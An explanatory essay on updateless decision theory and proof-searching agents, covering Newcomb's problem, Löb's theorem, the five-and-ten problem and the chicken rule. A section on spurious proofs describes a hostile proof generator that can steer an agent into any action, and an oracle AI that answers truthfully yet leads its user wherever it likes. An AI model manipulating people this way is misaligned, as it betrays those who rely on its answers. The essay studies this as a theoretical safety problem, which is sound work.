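# Logical strength and updateless decision procedures: how the power of an agent's proof system affects its choices

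## Agents that prove what their actions lead to

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice on which an agent should pick the policy that looks best from its starting point, without first conditioning on its observations. It grew out of discussions on the forum LessWrong in 2009, and its developers soon turned to mathematical logic to make it exact. They modelled the agent as a computer program with access to its own code and the code of its world. The program searches for proofs of what would follow from each possible action, then takes the action with the best proved result. How well such an agent chooses depends on how much it can prove. It must prove enough to tell what its actions lead to, but if it proves too much, it may work out its own action, or somebody's forecast of that action, before it has chosen, which can make its comparison of the options unreliable.

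### Newcomb's problem and the choice of a policy

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record sets out two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take that box alone, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor fills the boxes before the agent chooses.

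| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause. The choice cannot change what is in a box that is already closed, so the theory compares the two rows within each column. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more in either case, so the theory recommends two-boxing. Against an accurate predictor, agents who follow this advice get $1,000 and agents who take one box get $1,000,000. If the predictor is right only with probability *p*, one-boxers average 1,000,000*p* dollars and two-boxers average 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *p*), so one-boxers average more when *p* is above 0.5005.

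Many decision theorists still hold that two-boxing is rational. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) reply in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent that follows causal decision theory, and expects somebody to copy or predict it later, will rewrite its own code to stop following that theory. They take this as a reason to look for a theory that an agent would have no reason to abandon.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) proposed a decision theory that treats a choice from the position of a decision algorithm. The algorithm receives all its memories and sensory data as input and has to consider the consequences of returning one output instead of another. Every program that calls the algorithm on that input will receive the output it returns. Any program that computes the same function by other means will also produce that output, and a predictor's model of the agent may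 well be such a program. Dai treated the physical universe as one more program that contains the algorithm.

In this procedure, the agent never discards the possibilities that its observations exclude. Dai illustrated this with counterfactual mugging, a puzzle due to Vladimir Nesov. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the agent starts with $100 and the coin lands heads. An agent that updates on what it sees drops the tails branch from its calculation and refuses, since paying would now only lose it $100. Dai's algorithm keeps both branches and pays, because if the predictor is reliable, an agent that pays ends with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while one that refuses has $100 either way.

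In the 2009 version, the algorithm chose the best output for the one input it had received. In February 2010, Dai changed it to choose a whole strategy at once, with an output for every possible input. *Consequentialist formal systems* (Nesov, 2012) describes a coordination game of Dai's that shows why. Two copies of an agent learn that they are number 1 and number 2, and they win only if they pick different actions, A and B. If copy 1 decides only what to do on seeing "1", it has no reason to prefer either action. An agent that chooses the complete table "A on seeing 1, B on seeing 2" wins the game. Soares and Fallenstein call such a table a policy. They argue that an agent that selects policies cannot do worse than one that updates first, because it can always select the policy that imitates the updating agent, while the updating agent cannot always imitate it.

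Observations mostly play no role from here on. The agents below take no input and return a single action, but the same construction works if they return a policy instead.

### A world program with the agent inside it

Dai left one component blank. To compare outputs, the algorithm needs beliefs about what each would lead to, and Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that would somehow provide them. Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, filled the blank with a search for proofs. The world is a program U() that returns a utility, the agent is a program A() that returns an action, U() calls A(), and A() has access to the source code of both. Everything is deterministic. With action 1 for taking one box and action 2 for taking both, Newcomb's problem comes to a few lines:

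```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0   # the prediction
    clear  = 1000 if A() == 2 else 0      # the choice itself
    return opaque + clear
```

The agent is just as short when part of it is in words:

```
def A():
    look for proofs of statements "A()=a implies U()=u"
    return the action a with the largest u found
```

Slepnev's agent searches for proofs only up to a maximum length. In Newcomb's problem, the proofs are easy to find. If A()=1, the opaque box holds 1,000,000 and the agent leaves the clear box, so U() returns 1,000,000. If A()=2, the opaque box is empty and the agent takes both boxes, so U() returns 1,000. Neither proof depends on how A() computes its output. The agent proves both implications and returns 1.

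One of those two assumptions is false, since a deterministic program returns only one thing, and the agent might derive something harmful from it. Slepnev argues that a harmful derivation would imply that the axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent. Suppose the search found two different utilities for action 2, say 1,000 and 2,000. Then A()=2 would imply a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the search would also find that A()=2 implies a utility of a billion, provided it ran long enough to reach that slightly longer proof. The agent would then return 2, which would make A()=2 true, and the contradiction would follow from the axioms alone. So if the axioms are consistent, the agent never finds two utilities for one action, and every action looks to it like a coherent possibility, including those it won't take.

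U() has no parameters, and if the code of A() is substituted for each call to it, the output of U() is as fixed as the sum of 7 and 5. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) explains how the agent can still be said to choose. The code determines the output, but the agent need not know what that output is. It usually cannot infer whether "A()=1" is true, yet it can make the statement true by returning 1. If it has proved that A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000, returning 1 also determines the value of U(). Nesov calls a pair of implications that justifies an action in this way a "moral argument". The implication for the action not taken is vacuous because its premise is false, while the one for the action taken has a true premise and so determines the actual outcome.

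A proof search does not depend on where the calls to A() are. In Nesov's second version of the problem, the predictor runs a different program, agent2(), which always gives the same output as A() but need not resemble it in any other way. If the agent can prove that agent2() and A() return the same value, it finds the same two implications as before and takes one box. If one instead tries out each value only for the visible call to A() and leaves agent2() alone, the prediction stays fixed while the action changes, and two-boxing again looks better. Soares and Fallenstein count it as the great convenience of the proof-based approach that nobody has to give the agent a list of its copies. But the agent does have to find the proof, and whether it can depends on the system in which it is searching.

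### What a formal system can prove about itself

A formal system consists of a precise language, axioms and rules of inference, all explicit enough for a program to check whether a text is a valid proof. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard system for the natural numbers, with axioms for zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. Programs and proofs are strings of symbols, which can be encoded as numbers, so PA can also express statements such as "this program returns 1" or "this statement has a proof in PA". "P is provable" is usually written □P, with a subscript to name the system if it is unclear. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC) is a much stronger system, sufficient for nearly all of ordinary mathematics.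 It proves every statement about numbers that PA proves, and some that PA cannot.

A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, because contradictions are not true, but a consistent system can prove false statements. A reader gives an example in the comments under Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), which presents a later version of the proof-searching agent that he worked out with Nesov. The example is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", which is consistent if PA is, but cannot be sound.

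Such a system is consistent because of Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A consistent system does not prove its own consistency if a program can list its axioms and it contains enough arithmetic. The informal argument uses a sentence G, constructed so that G is true exactly when PA does not prove G. Suppose PA proved G. PA can verify any actual proof, so it would also prove "PA proves G", which is equivalent to the negation of G, and PA would be inconsistent. Hence if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, and so G is true. This argument can be carried out inside PA, so PA proves "if PA is consistent, then G". If PA also proved "PA is consistent", it would prove G, which a consistent PA cannot do.

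Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, extends the result. It says that if PA proves □P → P, meaning "if P is provable in PA, then P", then PA proves P. In symbols, □(□P → P) → □P. To see why, suppose that PA proves □P → P but does not prove P. Then PA with "not P" added as an axiom is consistent. From "not P" and □P → P, this enlarged system derives that PA does not prove P, which is equivalent to the enlarged system being consistent. So the enlarged system is consistent and proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids.

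Löb's theorem has a strange effect on programs that search for proofs about themselves. Let Q be a program that searches for a proof in PA that Q returns 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. PA proves that if "Q returns 1" is provable in PA, then Q returns 1, because Q's search would find the proof. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that Q returns 1, so the search succeeds. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) regard Löb's theorem as the biggest complication for agents that reason about their own actions, since it can lead a reasonable-looking agent to pick a $5 note over a $10 one (the five-and-ten problem).

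Gödel's theorem gives Slepnev's agent some protection. An onlooker can argue that the agent will find only two implications in Newcomb's problem and that, because 1,000,000 is more than 1,000, A() returns 1 and not 2. If the agent could prove this too, it could derive absurd utilities from the false assumption that it returns 2. A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post noticed that the search is sure to find only those two implications if PA is consistent, which PA does not prove. More generally, PA can never prove that it fails to prove a given statement, because an inconsistent PA would prove everything. This blocks one way the agent might learn its own action, but there are others.

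An onlooker needs a stronger proof system than the agent's to prove that the agent takes one box, which confused several readers of the 2011 post. If the agent searches for proofs in PA, the onlooker can make the argument in a system like ZFC, which proves that PA is sound. The argument can't be made in PA itself.

### More axioms, longer searches

"Strength" covers two different things here. One is what a system's axioms allow it to prove, given unlimited time to search. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so a PA agent can never prove that an endless search for a contradiction among PA's theorems will find none. If PA's consistency is added as an axiom, the proof takes one line. Logicians call the new system PA+1. It cannot prove its own consistency either, so adding that as a further axiom gives PA+2, and so on to PA+n for any n. Each system proves something that the previous one does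 not, and ZFC proves everything that any of them proves. The extra axioms can matter to an agent in ordinary situations. Soares and Fallenstein note that PA may be too weak to evaluate a policy when other agents in the environment are searching for proofs about what the UDT agent will do.

The other kind of strength is how many of its proof system's theorems an agent can find before it acts. Suppose a predictor's program runs for a billion steps and then returns "one box". PA and much weaker systems can prove this by writing out the run and checking each step, but the proof is about as long as the run. An agent that only inspects proofs of up to a million symbols will miss it, while an agent with the same axioms and a large enough budget will know the prediction before it acts.

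The limiting case is a provability oracle, an imaginary device that instantly tells the agent, without error, whether a statement has a proof. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, observes that a formal system completely describes the reasoning of an agent with such an oracle. The axioms alone then determine what the agent knows. For an agent without an oracle, the strength of the axioms and the amount of search both matter, and either can cause trouble. Even with weak axioms, an agent with a large search budget can prove more than is good for it.

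### Implications with false premises

Proving more truths can harm an agent because of what "implies" means in PA and ZFC. In these systems, "P implies Q" is the material conditional, which is false only when P is true and Q is false. P and Q don't need to be connected, and if P is false, the conditional is true whether Q is true or false.

Nesov applies this to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent takes both boxes. Then "A()=1" is false, so "A()=1 implies U()=0" is true, as is "A()=2 implies U()=1,000". An agent that found these two statements first and acted on them would conclude that one-boxing is worth nothing and take both boxes, which makes the statement about one-boxing true. The agent never believes anything false. The familiar implication, "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000", is also true, but the agent acts before finding it.

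So an agent that reasons only from truths can still choose badly, depending on which truths it receives. A reader of the 2010 post argued similarly that one cannot select a good "mathematical intuition" module by scoring it on accuracy, because a module could assign high probability only to true conditionals and still lead the agent to the worst action. *Consequentialist formal systems* goes further, concluding that an enemy who controlled the supply of proofs could make the agent take any action, whatever its preferences, using only valid proofs.

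The proof-searching agent relies on provability being a stricter standard than truth. When a proof of "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000" uses only the code of U(), the implication would hold for any agent placed in that world, so it seems fair to read it as describing what the action leads to. A reader of the 2011 post suggested using this restriction to U()'s code as a test for sound counterfactuals, but doubted that it covers all the good cases. It doesn't cover the version of Newcomb's problem with agent2(), where the agent has to study its own code to discover that the predictor's program matches it.

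A commenter on Nesov's post raised a more basic objection, using the example of a circuit. An engineer who specifies "if the sensor is active, switch on the light" means that the light depends causally on the sensor, which the material conditional "either the sensor is inactive or the light is on" does not express. One alternative is a causal calculus such as Judea Pearl's, in which one sets a variable to a new value and traces the effects. But Pearl's method starts from a model in which the agent's action is already a separate variable. Given only the source code of U() and A(), someone must first find everything in the world that depends on the agent's algorithm, and Slepnev told a reader who proposed something similar that nobody knew how to do this in general. Material conditionals need no such preparation, which is a real advantage, but it remains to be shown that the implications an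 agent proves will match what depends on its action. Soares and Fallenstein, who present the proof-based theory with some enthusiasm, end up unsure that logical implication is the right basis for counterfactual reasoning.

An agent can prove more about an action than the utility it leads to. In a comment on the 2011 post, Nesov spoke of "theories of consequences", which include everything the agent can prove about an action. Let S be the agent's formal system. The theory of consequences of action *a* is the set of all statements P for which S proves "A()=*a* implies P". Equivalently, it is everything S proves with "A()=*a*" as an added axiom. For action 2 in Newcomb's problem, this theory contains "the opaque box is empty" and "U()=1,000". If the agent takes one box, the theory describes a world that does not exist, which is not a defect as long as the theory is consistent.

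The agent can compare its actions only if the theory of each action's consequences contains a statement of the utility and no contradiction, since a contradictory theory contains every possible statement of the utility. An action's theory is contradictory exactly when S proves that the agent does not take that action. If a stronger system replaces S, each theory keeps everything it contained and may gain a missing statement of the utility, but it may also gain a contradiction.

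For an ordinary program with unlimited search, PA always proves what A() returns, because A() halts and PA proves the outcome of every computation that halts. The theory of every other action is therefore inconsistent. Nesov remarks that the most one can hope for from a program without an oracle is that it does not find the proof before it decides. This leaves open how strong a system should be if it has to prove a utility for each of the agent's actions without proving which one the agent will take.

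## Proofs that settle the agent's own action

Gödel's theorem stops a PA agent from predicting its own choice the way an onlooker does. Löb's theorem gives the agent another way to reach a conclusion about its own action, without having to prove that PA is consistent. The usual illustration is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it cares only about how much money it gets. Nobody is trying to predict it. It has its own source code and that of the world, which pays out whatever the agent picks:

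```
def U():
    if A() == 5:  return 5
    if A() == 10: return 10
```

The LessWrong wiki entry *5-and-10* describes two informal arguments by which an agent can wrongly choose $5 over $10. In the first, the agent supposes that it takes the $5. Because it knows that it always takes the larger sum, it concludes from this supposition that $5 is the larger sum, and so takes it. In the second, the agent reasons that it will never take the $5, because $10 is more. "I take the $5" is then false, and a false statement implies anything, so taking the $5 implies a payoff of a billion dollars. The entry adds that a program's vulnerability depends on what it can deduce about itself. Slepnev's 2010 agent can't make the second argument, since it cannot prove in PA that it will never take the $5. In the argument from Löb's theorem, the agent instead proves that it does take the $5, which makes the $10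 look worthless.

### A derivation in nine lines

The derivation comes from Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*. His agent has a provability oracle for PA and uses it like this:

```
def A():
    for each action a:
        for each utility u, in a fixed order:
            if PA proves "A()=a implies U()=u":
                record u for a and go on to the next action
    return the action with the highest recorded utility
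```

This agent records the first utility that the oracle confirms for an action and then stops searching, whereas Slepnev's 2010 agent acts on the largest utility it has proved. Suppose the agent here tries utility 5 first for action 5 and utility 0 first for action 10. PA then proves each of the following lines.

| Line | What PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A()=5 → U()=5 | The code of U() |
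| 2 | □(A()=5 → U()=5) | PA can check the proof of line 1 |
| 3* | The agent records 5 for action 5 | Line 2 and the search order |
| 4 | □(A()=5) → □(A()=5) | Any statement implies itself |
| 5 | □(A()=5) → □(A()≠10) | The agent returns only one action |
| 6 | □(A()=5) → □(A()=10 → U()=0) | A false premise implies anything |
| 7* | □(A()=5) → the agent records 0 for action 10 | Line 6 and the search order |
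| 8 | □(A()=5) → A()=5 | Lines 3 and 7: the agent prefers 5 to 0 |
| 9 | A()=5 | Line 8 and Löb's theorem |

The first three lines concern the action the agent will take, and none of them is odd. Taking the $5 yields 5, this is provable, and the agent finds the proof.

Lines 4 to 8 show what would follow if PA proved that the agent takes the $5. Adding a step or two to a proof of "A()=5" gives a proof of "A()≠10". One more step gives a proof of "A()=10 implies U()=0", because an implication with a refuted premise is a theorem whatever its conclusion. The agent would find this implication and record 0 for the $10 note. It would then compare 5 with 0 and take the $5. So PA proves that if "A()=5" is provable, then A()=5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A()=5", and since PA is sound, the agent does take the $5.

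By line 9, the proof no longer depends on the supposition. PA proves "A()=5", the oracle confirms that taking the $10 note implies a utility of 0, and the agent records that 0. PA also proves "A()=10 implies U()=10" directly from the code of U(), but the agent has already stopped querying the oracle about action 10.

Benson-Tilsen marks lines 3 and 7 with a star because they go from "there is a proof" to "the agent will find this proof". This step requires the agent to know a good deal about the order of its own search. In line 7, it must know that if "A()=10 implies U()=0" has a proof, it will find that proof before any proof that gives the $10 note a different utility. Without knowing this, the agent could still derive line 6, but it could not tell whether it would record 0 or 10 for the $10 note, so the derivation would stop at line 6.

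The same nine lines with 5 and 10 exchanged would seem to prove "A()=10". Benson-Tilsen points out that the starred steps cannot be available in both derivations, since PA would then be inconsistent. With the search order assumed here, the exchanged version fails at line 3, which would have to show that the agent records 10 for the $10 note. The agent tries 0 first, so it records 10 only if PA does not prove "A()=10 implies U()=0", and PA can never prove that a statement is unprovable in PA. If the agent instead tries 0 first for the $5 note and 10 first for the $10 note, the exchanged version works and the original fails at line 3. The agent then proves that it takes the $10 note, and takes it. It also records a spurious 0 for the $5 note, which does no harm. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the agent's success depends on an arbitrary detail of its search.

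Demski and Garrabrant give a second derivation, which doesn't rely on the search order. Their agent spends a fixed time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "A()=5 implies U()=x, and A()=10 implies U()=y", with x greater than y. If it finds one, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. Such a proof exists, although one would expect none to turn up. Let P be the statement with x=5 and y=0. If P is provable, the agent will find a proof of P or of another statement of this form, and either way it returns 5. That makes P true, because the first half is correct and the second has a false premise. So the provability of P implies P, and by Löb's theorem P is provable.

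The agent's choice therefore depends on how long it searches. With too little time to find such a proof, it falls back on its default and takes the $10. With enough time, Demski and Garrabrant report, it always takes the $5. Searching longer thus halves its payoff, even though the world and the axioms are the same. They admit to having "slightly cheated", because only the $5 action is triggered by a proof, while the $10 action is the default. If an agent instead accepts any proof about both actions and takes the better one, its choice again depends on the order in which it searches proofs. It takes the $10 if it looks at short proofs first, because the natural proofs are very short in such a simple world.

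### A valid proof from a hostile source

Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. Nesov and a LessWrong user called orthonormal asked for a formal version, and Slepnev (2012) supplied one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. In the example, an agent receives a purported proof that some action is best, checks it, and acts on it only if it is valid. This check does not protect the agent from spurious proofs, even though a valid proof in a sound system cannot have a false conclusion.

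Slepnev's first attempt passed the proof P directly to the agent as input. This cannot work, because P has to be about what the agent does on receiving P. It would have to contain a complete copy of itself along with other text, and no finite text is long enough for that. He therefore introduced a program Q that generates the proof. A short program can produce a very long proof, so the proof can mention Q without containing itself:

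```
def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10

def A(P):
    if P validly proves Best(a, u) for some a and u:
        return a
    return own_choice()
```

Action 1 gives a utility of 5, and any other action gives 10. Best(a, u) is short for two implications: if A(Q())=a, then U()=u, and if A(Q())≠a, then U()≤u. Together they reasonably define "action *a* is best". The function own_choice() can be any procedure, including an excellent one.

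Now let X be Best(1, 5), the statement that action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields at most 5. Q checks every possible proof in turn and returns the first one that proves X. X and Q refer to each other, which is possible through quining, a technique that lets a program refer to its own source code.

Suppose that X is provable. Q will then find a proof and return it. The agent will check the proof, find it valid and return 1, so U() will return 5. The first half of X is then true because its premise and conclusion are both true, and the second half is true because its premise is false. So if X is provable, X is true. This argument uses only the code of the three programs, and the formal system can reproduce it. The system therefore proves "if X is provable, then X", and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q finds the proof, the agent returns 1, and U() returns 5.

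In a comment on the post, Nesov wrote that Q is dangerous because it accepts only the spurious argument, not the natural ones, and because the agent acts on what Q finds. A proof of "action 2 is best" is also available, and an ordinary search would stop there. Q skips it, and this bias is enough to make Q's preferred conclusion true. Nesov called the result "a whole new level of Oracle AI unsafety", by which he meant that a system that does nothing but answer questions truthfully could still lead its user to do anything.

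However, Q takes exponential time because it enumerates proofs in order. Slepnev had tried to build the self-referential proof directly from the steps of Löb's theorem, but failed. Orthonormal asked whether somebody could write U() so that an agent that does its own search, enumerating proofs by length and acting on the first suitable one, is sure to find a chosen spurious proof first. Slepnev didn't know. A commenter proposed several versions of U(), and Slepnev's main objection to the early ones was that the agent might find some other proof earlier, in which case the provability of the bad statement does not make it true. Benson-Tilsen's starred steps face the same obstacle. Slepnev's own construction avoids it because Q looks only for a proof of a single statement.

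A similar failure can happen without anyone being hostile. Slepnev imagines a version of U() whose "else" branch runs a long, complicated computation but still returns 10. The natural proof that action 2 is best has to follow that computation, so it becomes correspondingly long. The spurious proof for action 1 stays about as short as before, because it doesn't have to establish what the other branch returns. A designer who tried to save time by telling the agent to look first at the actions likely to have shorter proofs might lead it to the spurious one. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about replacing a simple world with one that provably behaves in the same way but is harder to predict. If the long branch returns 0 instead of 10, the agent may take the correct action because of a spurious proof, and someone who looked only at its choice wouldn't notice the error.

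### A sound system and a bad choice

An obvious suspicion is that the formal system must have proved something false along the way. One reader of Slepnev's post raised this objection and then withdrew it, having seen that "A(Q())≠1 implies U()≤5" is true simply because the agent returns 1. The statements in the five-and-ten problem pass the same test. If the agent takes the $5, all of these are true:

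| Statement | Premise | Conclusion | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A()=5 implies U()=5 | True | True | True |
| A()=10 implies U()=0 | False | False | True |
| A()=10 implies U()=10 | False | False | True |

The last two conclusions are false because U() returns 5. Of the second and third statements, only the third correctly describes what would happen if the agent took the $10. Truth does not distinguish these two statements, and neither does the stricter standard of provability once PA proves "A()=5".

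Using a sounder or stronger system therefore does not solve the problem. Löb's theorem holds for every stronger system that a program can check in the same way, so an agent that searches in ZFC can go through the same nine lines with ZFC in place of PA. More thinking does not correct the mistake either, because the agent never takes the $10 and its belief about doing so is not false, so nothing it observes later will contradict that belief.

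### Which premise is to blame

One could try to do without Löb's theorem, the most conspicuous ingredient of the proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists the conditions that produce the theorem when a system can express sentences about itself. If the system proves P, it proves □P. If it proves □(P → Q) and □P, it proves □Q. And □P implies □□P. The paper argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief meet these conditions and become inconsistent once they allow self-reference. A logic of knowledge usually assumes "if I know P, then P" for every P, and by Löb's theorem this harmless-looking assumption makes every P provable. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the theorem. An agent reasoning in either one could not take the step from line 8 to line 9.

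But Löb's theorem can also help agents do well. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's source code before they play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that the other does. If "both cooperate" is provable, each program finds the proof it needs and cooperates, so the provability of the statement makes it true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is then provable, and both programs cooperate. The reasoning has the same form as Slepnev's, except that he arranged for a proof to bring about the choice of 5. The theorem applies equally to good and bad self-fulfilling statements, so it seems wrong to blame it for the way people have connected proofs to actions.

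The material conditional is a more likely cause, because line 6 depends on it entirely. A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* holds that the whole problem comes from using a logical "if" in place of a counterfactual "if" so as to reuse existing proof systems. On this view, the substitution works impressively often, and its limits are unsurprising. Benson-Tilsen mentions an alternative for simple worlds, where the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes. The agent can ask what U() would return if the agent were replaced by another program that takes the $10. Some programs do take the $10, so the implication has a true premise for them and the agent gets the correct answer, 10. He does not adopt this method because he wants to understand agents that use deduction to recognise copies of themselves, and such an agent has to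 reason about what follows if its own algorithm returns a given action.

*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) explains that agents can also use the material conditional safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had proposed an agent that takes an action only if it has proved that the action achieves a fixed goal. If the goal is a utility of at least 7, the agent might take the $10 after proving "A()=10 implies U()≥7". It cannot take the $5 after proving "A()=5 implies U()≥7", because taking the $5 would make the premise true and the conclusion false, and a sound system does not prove such an implication. This agent relies only on the implication about the action it takes, so the premise is always true. Slepnev's agent compares the two actions, so it also needs an implication about the action it rejects. That implication has a false premise, which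 makes it true whatever utility it gives for the rejected action.

A fixed goal isn't a general solution, since somebody has to choose the number 7. The problem can also arise for realistic agents, even if they seldom prove that an action is the best one possible. Fallenstein's example is an agent that has a fallback action and departs from it only if it proves that another action yields more. This design is much more modest, but it still compares actions. If the fallback is to take the $10 note, the agent can prove that it gets 1 if it takes the $10, and then take the $5, which makes the proof's premise false. Demski and Garrabrant's agent, with its default of 10, has this structure.

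Agents that don't use material conditionals can fail in the same way. If an agent uses conditional probabilities and is certain that it will not take an action, the expected utility of that action is zero divided by zero. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a subtler case. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which simple programs bet on them. If an agent judges its actions by the market's conditional bets, a rich enough trader can place bets that make the good action look bad. The agent then takes the other action, about which the trader has bet accurately. The bets about the good action don't count because their condition is false, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. The material conditional explains line 6, but replacing it will not help unless the replacement evaluates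 the untaken action correctly, and nothing in the market ensures that.

Benson-Tilsen mostly blames the agent's knowledge of itself, and concludes that it is dangerous for an agent to know in what order it would find proofs. A cruder example of the danger appears in the comments on *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, where one commenter proposed giving the agent its own decision rule as an axiom: if one action implies a higher utility than another, the agent does not take the other. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would then prove that it does not take both boxes. But this makes "I take both boxes" false, and a false statement implies anything, including a utility of a billion. By the same axiom, the agent does not take one box either, so the axioms contradict each other. Another commenter replied that the agent must not use such a rule while it is working out what its actions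 lead to. He thought this would hardly handicap the agent, because its decision depends on the result and should be unknown until then.

It is hard, however, to keep an agent ignorant in the right way. An agent needs its source code to recognise its copies, and the search order is part of that code. Demski and Garrabrant's derivation doesn't use the search order anyway. They argue that uncertainty about the hardware doesn't help much either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when it reasons about that case. Or it may believe that it would take the other action only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so expect that action to go badly because of the damage rather than the action itself. A reader of Slepnev's 2012 post suggested adding a small random chance of a different action, which would at least keep every premise possible.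 Slepnev replied that in Newcomb's problem one then has to say whether the agent and the predictor's copy share the random event. If they do, somebody has told the agent where its copies are, and if they don't, the agent still has to work out what its copies will do.

The remaining possible cause is the rule of acting on the first proof found, which is also the easiest to change. Suppose the agent of the nine-line derivation instead follows Slepnev's 2010 rule, considering every provable utility for an action and keeping the largest. If PA proved "A()=5", the agent would find that taking the $10 implies a utility of 0, but also that it implies a utility of a billion. It would take the $10, contrary to what PA had proved. Line 8 therefore fails, even though the agent keeps its conditional, its source code and its knowledge of the search order. Benson-Tilsen obtains the same protection by having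 the agent try the highest possible utility first, and Nesov's chicken rule does so by having it immediately take any action it proves it will not take. All of these changes make the agent respond to a proof about its own action in a way that would refute the proof. None of them protects an agent that accepts a single proof from somebody else without searching for others, because Q will hand over only the proof that leads the agent to take the $5.

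## The rule that keeps the agent's action unprovable

Of these changes, the chicken rule is the bluntest. Nesov worked it out in April 2011 for agents without an oracle. That December, Slepnev described a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that the rule gives a much neater result there. Slepnev wrote up the combination in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, where the agent has three steps:

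```
def A():
    for each action a:                           # step 1: the chicken rule
        if S proves "A()≠a": return a
    for each action a:                           # step 2
        find a u such that S proves "A()=a implies U()=u"
        if there is no such u: give up
    return the action with the highest u found   # step 3
```

S can be any formal system that can describe the two programs, such as PA. Slepnev calls step 1 "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If S proves that the agent won't take an action, the agent takes it, which makes the proved statement false. A sound S proves only true statements, so this cannot happen and step 1 never returns anything. Its only effect is to prevent such proofs.

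In the five-and-ten problem, the rule invalidates line 8 of the derivation that led to the $5. If PA proved that the agent takes the $5, it would also prove that the agent does not take the $10, and the agent would then take the $10. The provability of "A()=5" therefore no longer implies "A()=5", so Löb's theorem no longer applies.

One reader doubted that the oracle makes sense, because no halting oracle can answer every question about programs that call that same oracle. Slepnev replied that the agent only asks whether an ordinary search through the proofs of S would ever reach a given statement. The search makes no calls to the oracle, even if the statement is about programs that do.

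### Two lemmas for Newcomb's problem

Slepnev shows in two lemmas that this agent takes one box.

**Lemma 1.** S proves "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000" and "A()=2 implies U()=1,000".

Both follow from the code of U() alone. The only assumption S needs about the oracle is that it always gives the same answer to the same question. This ensures that the predictor's call to A() and the agent's own call return the same action.

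**Lemma 2.** S proves no other utility for either action.

Suppose S also proved "A()=1 implies U()=42". By Lemma 1, A()=1 would then imply that U() returns both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would prove "A()≠1". In step 1, the agent would return 1 or an action it checked earlier that S had also proved it would not take. S would then have proved something false, so a sound S does not prove the extra implication. The same argument works for action 2.

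Step 1 returns nothing, because a proof of "A()≠1" would also yield a proof of "A()=1 implies U()=42", which Lemma 2 rules out. Step 2 finds a utility of 1,000,000 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both, so step 3 returns 1.

Slepnev first wrote that a proof of a second utility would make S inconsistent. A reader corrected this to "unsound", because if the agent returns 1, then "A()=1" is true, but S may not be able to prove it. For the first action that the agent checks, S can prove that the agent returns it, so assuming that S is consistent is enough. Later actions need a somewhat stronger assumption.

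Another reader objected that a program that always returns 1 solves Newcomb's problem without any proofs. But that program would do badly in a world that rewards action 2, whereas Slepnev's three steps work unchanged in many worlds. For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical copies of the agent, S proves that both copies return the same action. Cooperating then implies the payoff for mutual cooperation and defecting implies the lower payoff for mutual defection, so both copies cooperate. Slepnev had no good solution for players with different algorithms.

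### Best according to the system

In a deterministic world, it is hard to say what makes a decision optimal, since material conditionals about the untaken actions are all true. Slepnev calls an action optimal relative to S if S proves a utility for every action and the utility for this one is the highest. By the argument of Lemma 2, a sound S proves at most one utility per action, so the comparison is unambiguous, and the agent always returns an optimal action if there is one. His 2010 agent had no such definition, because its choice also depended on a proof-length limit that the programmer had to set and that did not follow from the world program.

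The definition doesn't cover worlds in which S fails to prove a utility for some action. The agent gives up in such worlds, which are easy to write. A reader proposed treating every missing utility as zero. Slepnev agreed that the agent would then run, but he was reluctant to call its choice optimal, since such worlds often come from games between players with different payoffs, for which he had no good solution. He hoped that the worlds in which the agent does not give up would roughly match the "fair" decision problems, where the utility depends on the action but not on the algorithm that produced it, though he admitted that he had no strong argument for this.

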